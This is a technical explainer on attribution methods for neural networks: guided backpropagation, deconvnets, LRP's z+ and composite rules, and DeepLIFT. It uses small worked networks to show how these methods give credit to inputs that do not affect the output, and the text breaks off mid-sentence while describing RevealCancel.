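For a signal of 2 or −2, the rules give these values of T:

| Unit | R | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On (z > 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On (z > 0) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Off (z < 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Off (z < 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After this step, all three methods multiply T by the unit's incoming weights and add up the results for each input. They would give identical maps in a network without ReLUs.

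Users are still drawn to the sharp heatmaps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) names their relatively high resolution as the main strength of both modified methods. Sarpong and Commey, however, stress that the maps look much the same when random weights replace the trained ones.

### A null input with a score of 1

Adding a ReLU for x₁ to the earlier cancelling network gives three hidden units, a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂) and c = ReLU(x₂), and the output

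y = a + b − c

As before, x₂ is a null input. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three units are on and y = 1.

The backward pass sends 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to c. The gradient rule passes on all three signals, so x₂ receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the gradient is (1, 0). Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 at c with zero, so x₂ receives only the 1 from b and the scores are (1, 1). The deconvnet also gives (1, 1). At x₂ = −1, b and c are off and guided backpropagation correctly gives x₂ a score of zero, but the deconvnet still gives (1, 1).

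DeepLIFT gives the correct scores here, (1, 0). With a reference of zero, b and c both move from 0 to 1 as x₂ does, so both multipliers are 1. The two paths from x₂ therefore contribute 1 and −1, which cancel.

The false credit can be arbitrarily large. If the output weights of b and c are 100 and −100, guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of 100 and x₁ a score of 1, even though only x₁ affects the output. The signals from b and c would cancel when added at x₂, but the rule removes the negative one before the addition. This error occurs only when the opposing paths run through separate ReLUs. If x₂ instead fed a single unit whose output the last layer both added and subtracted, the two signals would cancel before reaching the ReLU, and x₂ would get a score of zero.

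Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that the additional ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. We can see the consequence by explaining −y instead of y. The gradient only changes sign, to (−1, 0), but guided backpropagation now deletes the signals at a and b and keeps the one at c. The result is (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the null input.

Deleting negative signals can also hide an input that matters. In the earlier network f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so guided backpropagation and the deconvnet give x₂ a score of zero for every input. But at (3, 1), setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues use this kind of network to show that both methods violate another axiom, Sensitivity(a). *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) states that this axiom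 requires a feature to get a non-zero score if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and their predictions differ.

The three-unit network proves that false credit is possible, but not that it is common in trained networks. The null patches of Khakzar and colleagues don't settle this either, because guided backpropagation scored slightly better on them than the plain gradient did.

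### How the map turns into a copy of the image

Researchers noticed early on that the sharp maps barely depend on what they are meant to explain. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi gave a "partially negative" answer to whether deconvolutional architectures are useful for visualising neurons. To explain this behaviour mathematically, Nie, Zhang and Patel argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

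Their proof concerns a small convolutional network with random weights. The network cuts the image into overlapping patches u₁, u₂, … and compares each patch with N filters w₁, …, w_N. A ReLU follows, and a fully connected layer adds the results up to give the logit:

f = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · uⱼ)

Here Vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to this logit, and the network has no biases. Nie and colleagues assume that every entry of V and of the filters is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

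Guided backpropagation sends the following signal to patch j:

Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · uⱼ > 0

If N is large, this sum is close to N times its average term, and the average is a product of two factors:

1. The average of max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) is c/√(2π). It is positive because the backward ReLU has removed all the negative weights.
2. The condition wᵢ · uⱼ > 0 keeps only filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their components at right angles to the patch average out to zero, but the components along it don't. Counting the excluded filters as zero, the average is c/√(2π) times uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖, the patch scaled to length 1.

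The signal at each patch is therefore proportional to the patch itself. If the patches all have about the same length ‖uⱼ‖ and we ignore the borders, putting them back in their places gives the image. The result doesn't depend on which logit we choose, because the logit's weights V enter only through their average, which is the same for every logit.

The gradient uses Vᵢⱼ in place of max(Vᵢⱼ, 0). Because Vᵢⱼ averages zero, positive and negative copies of the patch cancel, and what remains looks like random noise. The three-unit network is a small example of this, where x₂ is a one-pixel patch and b and c are two filters with weight 1 and output weights of 1 and −1. The two copies of the patch cancel in the gradient, while guided backpropagation keeps the positive one.

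The deconvnet also removes negative weights, but it does not apply the condition wᵢ · uⱼ > 0. The filters then point in all directions and average out, so the theory predicts noise. With max-pooling, however, the deconvnet begins to reproduce the image too, because pooling mostly selects units that are on, which approximately restores the condition. The selection is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

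The effect also depends on small filters. To keep the error below ε, the number of filters must grow roughly in proportion to the filter size divided by ε². For a filter with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and an error of 0.1, this means on the order of a thousand filters. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes the whole image as input, so for a 224 × 224 image with three colours, the same formula gives about 15 million units, ignoring constants.

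Experiments with random weights supported this. On a picture of a tabby cat, in a convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. Adding max-pooling made the cat visible in the deconvnet's map as well. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the picture, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

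### How far the proof reaches

Natural images violate the assumption that all patches have the same length. Without that assumption, the formula divides each patch by its own length, so a faint patch appears as strongly as a bright one. The result still shows the image, with its local contrast evened out.

The extension to deep networks is less rigorous. Nie and colleagues argue that the signals reaching the first convolutional layer of a deep random network are again independent with mean zero, so the original argument applies. They ignore the influence of any single weight on whether its unit is on, but many such small influences add up to recover the image in the first layer. In a deep guided backward pass, the signals reaching that layer should therefore be positive on average. This does not undermine the conclusion, because positive signals also reproduce the image. Nie and colleagues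 also found that both modified methods reproduced fine detail in a random VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights.

A more important limit is that a random network has hardly any null inputs. Almost every pixel raises or lowers the logit a little, and the noisy gradient measures these effects correctly. The theorem shows that the guided map contains almost no information about the logit, but not that the pixels the map highlights are irrelevant.

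Nie and colleagues have no theorem for trained networks, because trained weights are not independent random draws. They argue informally that trained filters cover only some kinds of patches, so a patch that activates no filter disappears from the map. They add that first-layer filters often respond to edges, so patches with edges survive. This is why they speak of partial recovery, and why guided maps of a trained VGG-16 resemble the output of a simple edge detector, but with some of the background suppressed.

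Their other argument is meant to explain why the class makes no difference. They picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that the incoming weights had nearly the same histogram. From this they infer that all units in the layer have nearly the same guided map, so it hardly matters how a logit combines them. The histograms alone don't support this inference. Suppose one unit has weights of 1 for the left half of the image and −1 for the right half, and another unit has the reverse. Their histograms are identical, but guided backpropagation highlights the left half for one and the right half for the other. The argument also has to assume that the arrangement of the weights is largely unrelated to image content.

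### Do trained networks show the effect?

The evidence for trained networks is therefore experimental. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, computed maps for two randomly chosen logits per image, and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. The gradient's large distance is weak evidence that it finds the pixels relevant to a class, because two noisy maps will also be far apart. The small distance for guided backpropagation is more informative, since a method that explains a particular logit should give different maps for unrelated logits.

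They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. This fits the theory, which predicts that these two maps will stay the same if the image looks the same. However, this is only one image, and a network could in principle use the same pixels as evidence for both classes.

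Nie and colleagues also tested which layers shape the map by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. But loading trained weights into the last convolutional block and the layers after it changed almost nothing, even though these include the fully connected layers that compute the logits. The map of a trained network therefore depends on what the network has learned, mainly on which patches activate its convolutional filters. This doesn't show that the maps are unrelated to the network's decisions, as Nie and colleagues claim, because a patch that activates no filter cannot affect the decision either.

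All these tests use networks from 2014 and 2015. On a ResNet-50, where some connections skip layers, the maps were similar but also had grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues attributed these textures to the skip connections but did not test this explanation. Sixt and colleagues later reported that their results agree with this account of guided backpropagation.

### Does it help to read the map as information instead of scores?

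A map that resembles the image might still be useful if nobody reads it as a list of scores for individual inputs. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) defends guided backpropagation, LRP and related methods on this basis, arguing that their maps show the input information that the network used in its decision. Their theory centers on alignment, the cosine of the angle between the map and the input, which is 1 if the map is proportional to the input and 0 if the two are at right angles.

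Deleting negative signals favours alignment with the input x because of how the first layer's weights are summed. A first-layer unit without a bias is on only if its weight vector w satisfies w · x > 0. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of the units that are on, each multiplied by a factor that is never negative. The total therefore also has a positive product with x, unless the total is zero. The gradient can include negative factors, so its product with x may be negative. This argument does not assume random weights, so it suits trained networks better than the proof by Nie and colleagues. But it shows only that the cosine between the total and x is positive, and a cosine as small as 0.01 would not produce a recognisable picture.

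Zheng and colleagues tested their theory by changing the distribution of the weights, removing weights, and using networks with backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model). These tests can show whether alignment explains how the maps look and why they change little when the weights are randomized, but not whether an input with no effect deserves credit.

For the three-unit network, the theory explains the error but does not remove it. At input (1, 1), the guided map (1, 1) has the maximum alignment of 1, while the correct gradient (1, 0) has only 0.71. At (1, 3), the maps are the same, but their alignments are 0.89 and 0.32. The correct map's alignment falls as the irrelevant input grows, so high alignment can't be evidence that a map shows what the output depends on.

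In the three-unit network, x₂ makes no difference to the only output, although one could say the network uses x₂, since b and c are both on and carry its value to the last layer. Guided backpropagation gives the map (1, 1) for this network and also for y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₂ matters as much as x₁, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart. Crediting x₂ is easier to defend in a classifier with many logits, because a pattern that cancels out for one class may decide the score for another. A map of everything the network processes should include that pattern, and if maps are read this way, the similarity between those for different classes is less troubling.

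When an input lowers the output, the guided map also fails as a map of the information the network used. In y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1), x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a map of the information used would have to include it. The guided map is (1, 0) because guided backpropagation keeps only paths along which every signal is positive. The map can still help someone who wants to see which patterns excite a unit, as Zeiler and Fergus did, but it doesn't show whether the output would change if a pattern were missing.

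## Why do positive-only relevance rules lose track of the layers that decide?

Guided backpropagation credits a null input because it deletes negative signals during the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a similar flaw when it divides a unit's relevance among positive contributions only. In networks with several layers, this rule also produces a relevance map that hardly depends on the later layers, although those layers determine which features count for which class.

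### The z⁺ rule

A unit's relevance is the share of the logit that LRP gives it. Let aᵢ be the activation of a lower unit and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit j above. Its contribution to unit j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-z, divides unit j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions. The z⁺ rule first sets all negative contributions to zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ ) Rⱼ, where z⁺ = max(z, 0)

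LRP-z, which matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, gives noisy maps and becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is the denominator. The αβ rule therefore handles positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but the z⁺ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

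Deep Taylor decomposition uses the z⁺ rule in every layer whose inputs cannot be negative. Excitation backpropagation, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, arrives at the same rule by treating a unit's relevance as the probability that the unit wins a competition, so relevance is never negative. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that excitation backpropagation is equivalent to LRP with the z⁺ rule in all layers.

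In the three-unit network from before, y = a + b − c with a = ReLU(x₁) and b = c = ReLU(x₂), the input x₂ cancels out. At (1, 1), the three contributions to y are 1, 1 and −1. The z⁺ rule ignores the −1 and splits the output between a and b, so x₁ and x₂ each get 0.5. LRP-z gives the correct scores, (1, 0). Because the z⁺ scores add up to the output, any score given to x₂ reduces the score of x₁. At (1, 9), x₂ gets 0.9 and x₁ only 0.1, although x₁ alone determines the output.

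Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built such a cancellation into a trained classifier, VGG19. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, connected only to that photograph. When explaining one head's logit, LRP correctly gave the other three photographs no credit. They then inserted a layer with two extra units that sum the activations from those three photographs, one with a positive and one with a negative sign, so that the two cancel in the next layer. The new network computes the same function, but the z⁺ rule gave nearly all the credit to the three photographs, which cannot affect the logit. The rule can therefore fail almost completely on a large network, though nobody knows how often training produces such units.

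### Why the later layers stop mattering

For a given image, the shares in each layer form a matrix. Column j lists how unit j divides its relevance among the units below, so its entries are never negative and, biases aside, add up to 1. The backward pass multiplies these matrices:

map = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

Here Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the image, and v is the relevance at the top. In 2020, Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product loses almost all information about v as the number of layers grows.

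Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each column of the product of these matrices is the map we get if all the relevance starts at the corresponding top unit.

| Layers | First column | Second column | Cosine between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.72 |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 0.992 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

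We can picture the columns of Z₁ as arrows from the origin, with a cone between them. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further matrix produces a cone inside the previous one, until all the arrows point in practically the same direction. The product then has rank 1, so it equals cdᵀ for two fixed vectors c and d. Multiplying it by any v gives c times the single number dᵀv, so the top layers can change the scale of the map, and sometimes its sign, but not its pattern.

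The theorem covers any sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that have no zero columns and approach a limit. The limit must have no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the units they correspond to draw on entirely different units below.

A step from the proof shows why this condition matters. Let v₁, v₂, … be the columns of the product so far, scaled to length 1, and let s be the smallest cosine between any two of them. The next matrix combines them into new columns, using non-negative weights aᵢ for one column and bⱼ for another. The cosine between these two new columns satisfies

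cosine ≥ Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (Σᵢ aᵢ × Σⱼ bⱼ) ≥ s

The first inequality holds because the length of a sum of arrows is never more than the sum of their lengths. The second holds because no product vᵢ · vⱼ is smaller than s. So the cone never widens. If some aᵢ and bᵢ are both positive, the sum includes the term vᵢ · vᵢ = 1, which raises the result above s, and the cone narrows. With the identity matrix there is no such overlap, so the cone stays the same.

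Dense layers meet the conditions for convergence, but in convolutional layers distant units share no inputs, so the convergence is only local at first. The pattern across channels becomes fixed at each location, but the amount of relevance can still differ between locations. Overlapping filters gradually mix relevance between locations as well.

The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each filter as covering a single location. For non-negative matrices, the cosine between columns approached 1 exponentially. After seven multiplications, the columns differed only by rounding errors.

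### What the map can no longer show

Convergence alone doesn't make a map wrong. In a network whose weights are all positive, the inputs may really have similar effects on every top unit, and similar maps would then be correct. The error appears when a later layer subtracts. Suppose the five layers in the table have those entries as weights and end in the units h₁ and h₂. We then add two logits:

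y₁ = 0.505h₁ − 0.495h₂, y₂ = 0.505h₂ − 0.495h₁

With unrounded weights, and for inputs that cannot be negative, such as pixel brightness, y₁ is about 0.01x₁ and y₂ is about 0.01x₂, so each logit depends on only one input. But at (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives the other input 49.5% of the credit for each logit. The last layer discards one input for each class, and the maps do not show this. If the later layers of an image classifier discard a whole region in this way, the region can stay just as bright on the map.

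Sixt and colleagues show the same insensitivity in a trained VGG-16. For one photograph, they computed z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both to the range from 0 to 1. The absolute differences between the two maps added up to only 0.000371 (the L1 norm).

Several things may explain why people did not recognise the cause earlier. When nobody knows what the correct map looks like, people can easily blame the network for a strange one. Standard image datasets also mostly have one labelled object per picture, so nobody needs to compare classes. In some applications, the flaw may not matter much. For example, researchers have used the z⁺ rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features may be enough to predict the disease.

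### Measuring the convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured how much information remains after the backward pass. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with a random vector, propagated it down using each method's own rule, then repeated this with a second random vector and computed the cosine between the two results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The small network had four convolutional and two dense layers.

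All the methods except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 and gave noisier maps. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in the six-layer network, its median cosine was within a millionth of 1, so the problem does not require a very deep network.

In convolutional layers, however, each location has its own cosine. A value near 1 shows that the pattern across channels has become fixed, but the amount of relevance at each location could still vary, and that amount determines which regions look bright. The nearly identical cat and dog maps are more direct evidence that the regions stay the same too. Tests with random logits and randomised weights also support this.

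A method can have the same problem even if its matrices contain negative entries. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converges. So does PatternNet, which replaces each unit's weights with a direction estimated from the training data. These directions are all biased towards the direction in which the layer's activations vary most, so the products align even though negative numbers are allowed.

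### What DeepLIFT does differently

The two methods that did not converge let positive and negative relevance interact. LRP-z does this by keeping the sign of every contribution. DeepLIFT, in the form that Sixt and colleagues analysed, carries two signals down, one for positive and one for negative relevance. At a linear layer, the new positive signal is the positive weights times the old positive signal plus the negative weights times the old negative signal. The new negative signal combines the two old signals in a similar way.

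Sixt and colleagues then removed this mixing by passing the positive signal only through positive weights and the negative signal only through negative ones. Two negative matrices multiplied together give a positive matrix, so both signals now pass through products that the theorem covers. As predicted, the altered version converged and was one of the fastest to do so, although rounding problems spoiled its results in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different methods because only one part of the rule changed. The experiment shows that the mixing preserves information from the later layers, but not that DeepLIFT divides the credit correctly.

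### Do composite rules restore the missing information?

Users of LRP had noticed that z⁺ maps are insensitive to the class, and a common remedy is to use different rules at different depths. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended LRP-z for the final dense layers and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) adopts such a composite as best practice. The composite in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and a special rule for bounded pixel values at the input. The ε rule is LRP-z with a small constant in the denominator. The γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged.

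Sarpong and Commey describe composite maps as empirically more faithful than those from any single rule, but *EVO-LRP* (2025) points out that nobody has rigorously validated the usual choices of rule for each layer. A composite can still credit a null input. In the three-unit network at (1, 1), the γ rule gives x₂ a score of γ/(1 + 2γ), which is 1/6 for the common choice γ = 0.25 and approaches the z⁺ score of 0.5 as γ grows.

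Sixt and colleagues tested two composites and found that they only delay the convergence. In VGG-16, the dense layers keep their information, but it begins to disappear where the αβ rule takes over. Changing the later weights mainly makes whole areas of the maps brighter or darker, while the fine detail within each area stays the same. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent global convergence either. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations, so a few 3 × 3 filters in sequence mix nearly all of them.

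Rao and colleagues later obtained better results with composites. They again used grids of four photographs, but this time all four could influence every logit, and they measured how much of the positive credit fell on the photograph of the logit's class. A composite of the ε rule in the dense layers and the z⁺ rule in all but the first convolutional layer outperformed every other method they tested, in both VGG19 and ResNet152. When they replaced z⁺ with the γ rule and set γ to 0.01 or less, the maps at the input located the right photograph poorly.

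Their explanation is that the dense layers determine which locations receive positive relevance, and the positive-only rule preserves these signs down to the image. The input map therefore depends largely on the coarse map at the last layer, which fits what Sixt and colleagues saw in VGG-16. A composite can point to the right area, but it leaves out negative contributions from the layers in between, so it may credit details within that area that those layers cancel. The score also favours such rules because it counts only positive credit.

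The good result on ResNet-152 is harder to reconcile with the global convergence on ResNet-50. Image size may explain the difference. The grids were 448 pixels wide, which leaves 14 × 14 locations in the last layers, too many for a few small filters to mix completely. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Subtracting the map of the other classes

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proposed contrastive LRP, which computes a second map for the opposite of the chosen class and subtracts it from the map for the chosen class. In the version that Sixt and colleagues analyse, the second map starts from all the other logits, and both maps are scaled to the same total before the subtraction. In the 2018 evaluation, contrastive LRP did better than plain LRP, but its maps for similar classes remained similar.

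After five layers, the maps for y₁ and y₂ above are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.01, −0.01), which is small but correctly shows that x₁ supports the first class and x₂ the second. With only two inputs, however, the difference between two maps with equal totals always has the form (d, −d). In a large network, repeated averaging can shrink some differences much faster than others, and the slowest to shrink may then dominate the result whichever classes we compare.

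Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction does not fix the underlying convergence. They also reject the 2018 explanation that the insensitivity comes from missing ReLU masks and pooling switches. They object similarly to contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts a second matrix, computed from the negated weights, but only in the final dense layer. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but if a network had more dense layers below, the z⁺ rule would make them insensitive again.

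### Later objections

Zheng and colleagues object that the rank-1 theory implies that no change to the top layers can alter the map. When they set most of the top weights of VGG-16 to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in a dense layer, the maps lost much of their content. Replacing the weights with random ones had a far smaller effect. The loss of content is evidence against complete convergence in the layers below, but it does not contradict the theorem. Deleting most of the weights can leave units with no shared inputs, which the theorem excludes, and convolutional layers may converge only locally. Zheng and colleagues are right that the theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which Sixt and colleagues also treat as a different failure.

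LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which criticises tests that randomise the later layers but does not address the rank-1 theorem. They argue that if the early layers do not respond to an input, no later layer can make it matter, so a correct map must keep part of its pattern when the later layers change. This is true for such inputs, but in the example with y₁ and y₂, the early layers respond to both inputs and the last layer discards one, so the correct map depends on the last layer.

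They also tested the maps by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image one after another and measuring how far the prediction fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Their maps therefore highlight regions that matter to the prediction. But a map that highlights the main object regardless of the class would also do well on photographs with a single labelled object, so this test cannot rule out the failure that Sixt and colleagues describe.

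## How can DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP credit an input the function ignores?

Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule credit irrelevant inputs because they discard negative contributions. DeepLIFT keeps them, and Sixt and colleagues found that its maps still depend on the later layers. But DeepLIFT can give a score to an input that never changes the output. The error comes from the ratios it uses in place of slopes. These ratios depend on how a network's units are connected, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. DeepSHAP has the same problem because it uses the same ratios.

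### Multipliers in place of slopes

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to handle saturation, where an input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the output. The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is saturated at (1, 1), where its gradient is zero for both inputs.

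DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference and on the actual input and compares every unit's value in the two runs. Let Δ stand for the change from the first run to the second. DeepLIFT divides each unit's change among the units that feed into it, so that their contributions add up to the whole change. A unit's multiplier is its contribution divided by its own change. Three rules determine the multipliers:

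- Linear rule: in a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is its weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it gets no credit.
- Rescale rule: for a ReLU, or any other function of one number, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. If the input has hardly changed, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope.
- Chain rule: to get the multiplier from an input to the output, multiply the multipliers along each path and add up the paths.

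An input's score is its change times its multiplier. In the saturated example with reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. Each input has weight −1 in that sum, and the ReLU's output also has weight −1, so each input gets a score of 1/2, the same as its Shapley value.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its attributions. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to more than 10 as x passes 10, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's attribution to x equals the change in the output.

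### Finite steps with more than one input

The chain rule for derivatives is a theorem, so it gives the derivative of the whole function whatever the intermediate steps. DeepLIFT adopts the same rule for multipliers by definition, so its result can depend on those steps. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the rule preserves completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the total change in output, but completeness does not determine how that total is divided among the inputs.

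The chain rule holds for finite differences along a single chain of numbers, because the intermediate differences cancel. If u changes by 2, v by 6 and w by 3, then 3/2 = 6/2 × 3/6. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule fails for finite differences, but the inequality they print to show this is an equality. Their objection holds only when several inputs feed into one unit.

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a − 1 − b), where a goes from 0 to 3 and b from 0 to 1. If b changes first, the output stays at 0. If a changes first, the output rises to 2 and b then lowers it to 1. The effect of b per unit of change is therefore 0 or −1, depending on a. The Rescale rule changes both inputs together. The sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2 and b's is −1/2. This is a reasonable compromise for this unit, but the 1/2 depends on where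 the unit's sum starts and ends, and another network can produce the same output through units whose sums start and end at other values.

### One function, two sets of scores

Sundararajan and colleagues provide such a pair of networks, which the first section introduced:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the sums inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is smaller, both outputs are 0. The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. With the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives these multipliers:

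| Unit | Sum before the ReLU | Output | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f: ReLU(x₁) | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| f: ReLU(x₂) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| f: outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| g: ReLU(x₁ − 1) | −1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 2/3 |
| g: ReLU(x₂) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| g: outer ReLU | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |

For f, x₁ gets 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5. For g, x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x₂ gets −1. Both pairs add up to 1, the change in the output.

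Sundararajan and colleagues stop at this disagreement. Subtracting one network from the other turns it into false credit. Consider

y = f − g + x₃

Since f and g always cancel, y equals x₃, and x₁ and x₂ are null inputs. DeepLIFT scores the two halves separately and adds the results, so x₁ gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values give both inputs zero because these methods depend only on the function. The plain gradient, whose saturation problem DeepLIFT was meant to fix, also gives both inputs zero.

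The false scores can be arbitrarily large. In 100(f − g) + x₃, they are −50 and 50. Checking completeness does not reveal them, because they add up to zero and x₃ still gets its correct score. In (f − g) + x₁, the output is 3 and depends only on x₁, but x₁ gets a score of 2.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. These scores also add up to the correct total.

A method violates implementation invariance if it gives different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The same subtraction makes any such method give a nonzero score to an input the combined network ignores, provided that the method's scores add or subtract as the outputs do when a last layer combines the two networks.

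### Why one hidden layer is safe

With only one hidden layer, this error cannot occur, because the Rescale rule then gives the same scores as integrated gradients. Let the network be

y = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(zⱼ), where zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it changes at a constant rate along the straight line that integrated gradients follow. The average slope of the ReLU is then its total rise divided by the total change in zⱼ, which is exactly the Rescale multiplier. Both methods therefore give xᵢ the score

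Δxᵢ × Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢ × ΔReLU(zⱼ)/Δzⱼ

Ancona and colleagues proved in 2017 that the Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with its average slope between the function's baseline and actual inputs. With one hidden layer, this gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, which satisfy the null-input axiom, so the Rescale rule satisfies it too.

With a second layer, the sum inside a unit can change at a varying rate. In g, let α be the fraction of the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The first unit turns on at α = 1/3. The outer sum falls from 0 to −1/3 up to that point, then rises to 1, crossing zero at α = 1/2. The outer unit is therefore on for only half of the way, so its average slope is 1/2. But the Rescale rule uses only the end points, 0 and 1, and gives a multiplier of 1.

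Using the correct average for each unit would not be enough either. In g, the two averages on the path from x₁, 2/3 and 1/2, multiply to 1/3. But both units are on together for half of the way from the baseline to the input, so the average of the product is 1/2. Integrated gradients uses this 1/2 and gives g the scores (1.5, −0.5). The Rescale rule gives f the same scores because no unit in f's first layer switches between the baseline and the input, so the outer sum changes at a constant rate. The exact Shapley values are also (1.5, −0.5), so DeepLIFT is right about f and wrong about g by both standards.

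If no unit switches between the reference and the actual input, every multiplier equals the ordinary slope, and null inputs get zero credit in a network of any depth. False credit under the Rescale rule therefore requires at least two layers of nonlinear units, some of which switch between the two inputs. Trained image classifiers normally meet both conditions, but nobody knows how often this produces large errors.

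### Does RevealCancel fix the problem?

Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel. They motivate it with min(x₁, x₂), written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On this function, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. RevealCancel gives each input half the credit, as the Shapley value does.

The rule separates the positive contributions to a unit's sum, Δz⁺, from the negative ones, Δz⁻, and treats them as two players. If z₀ is the sum at the reference, the positive group's share of the change in output is

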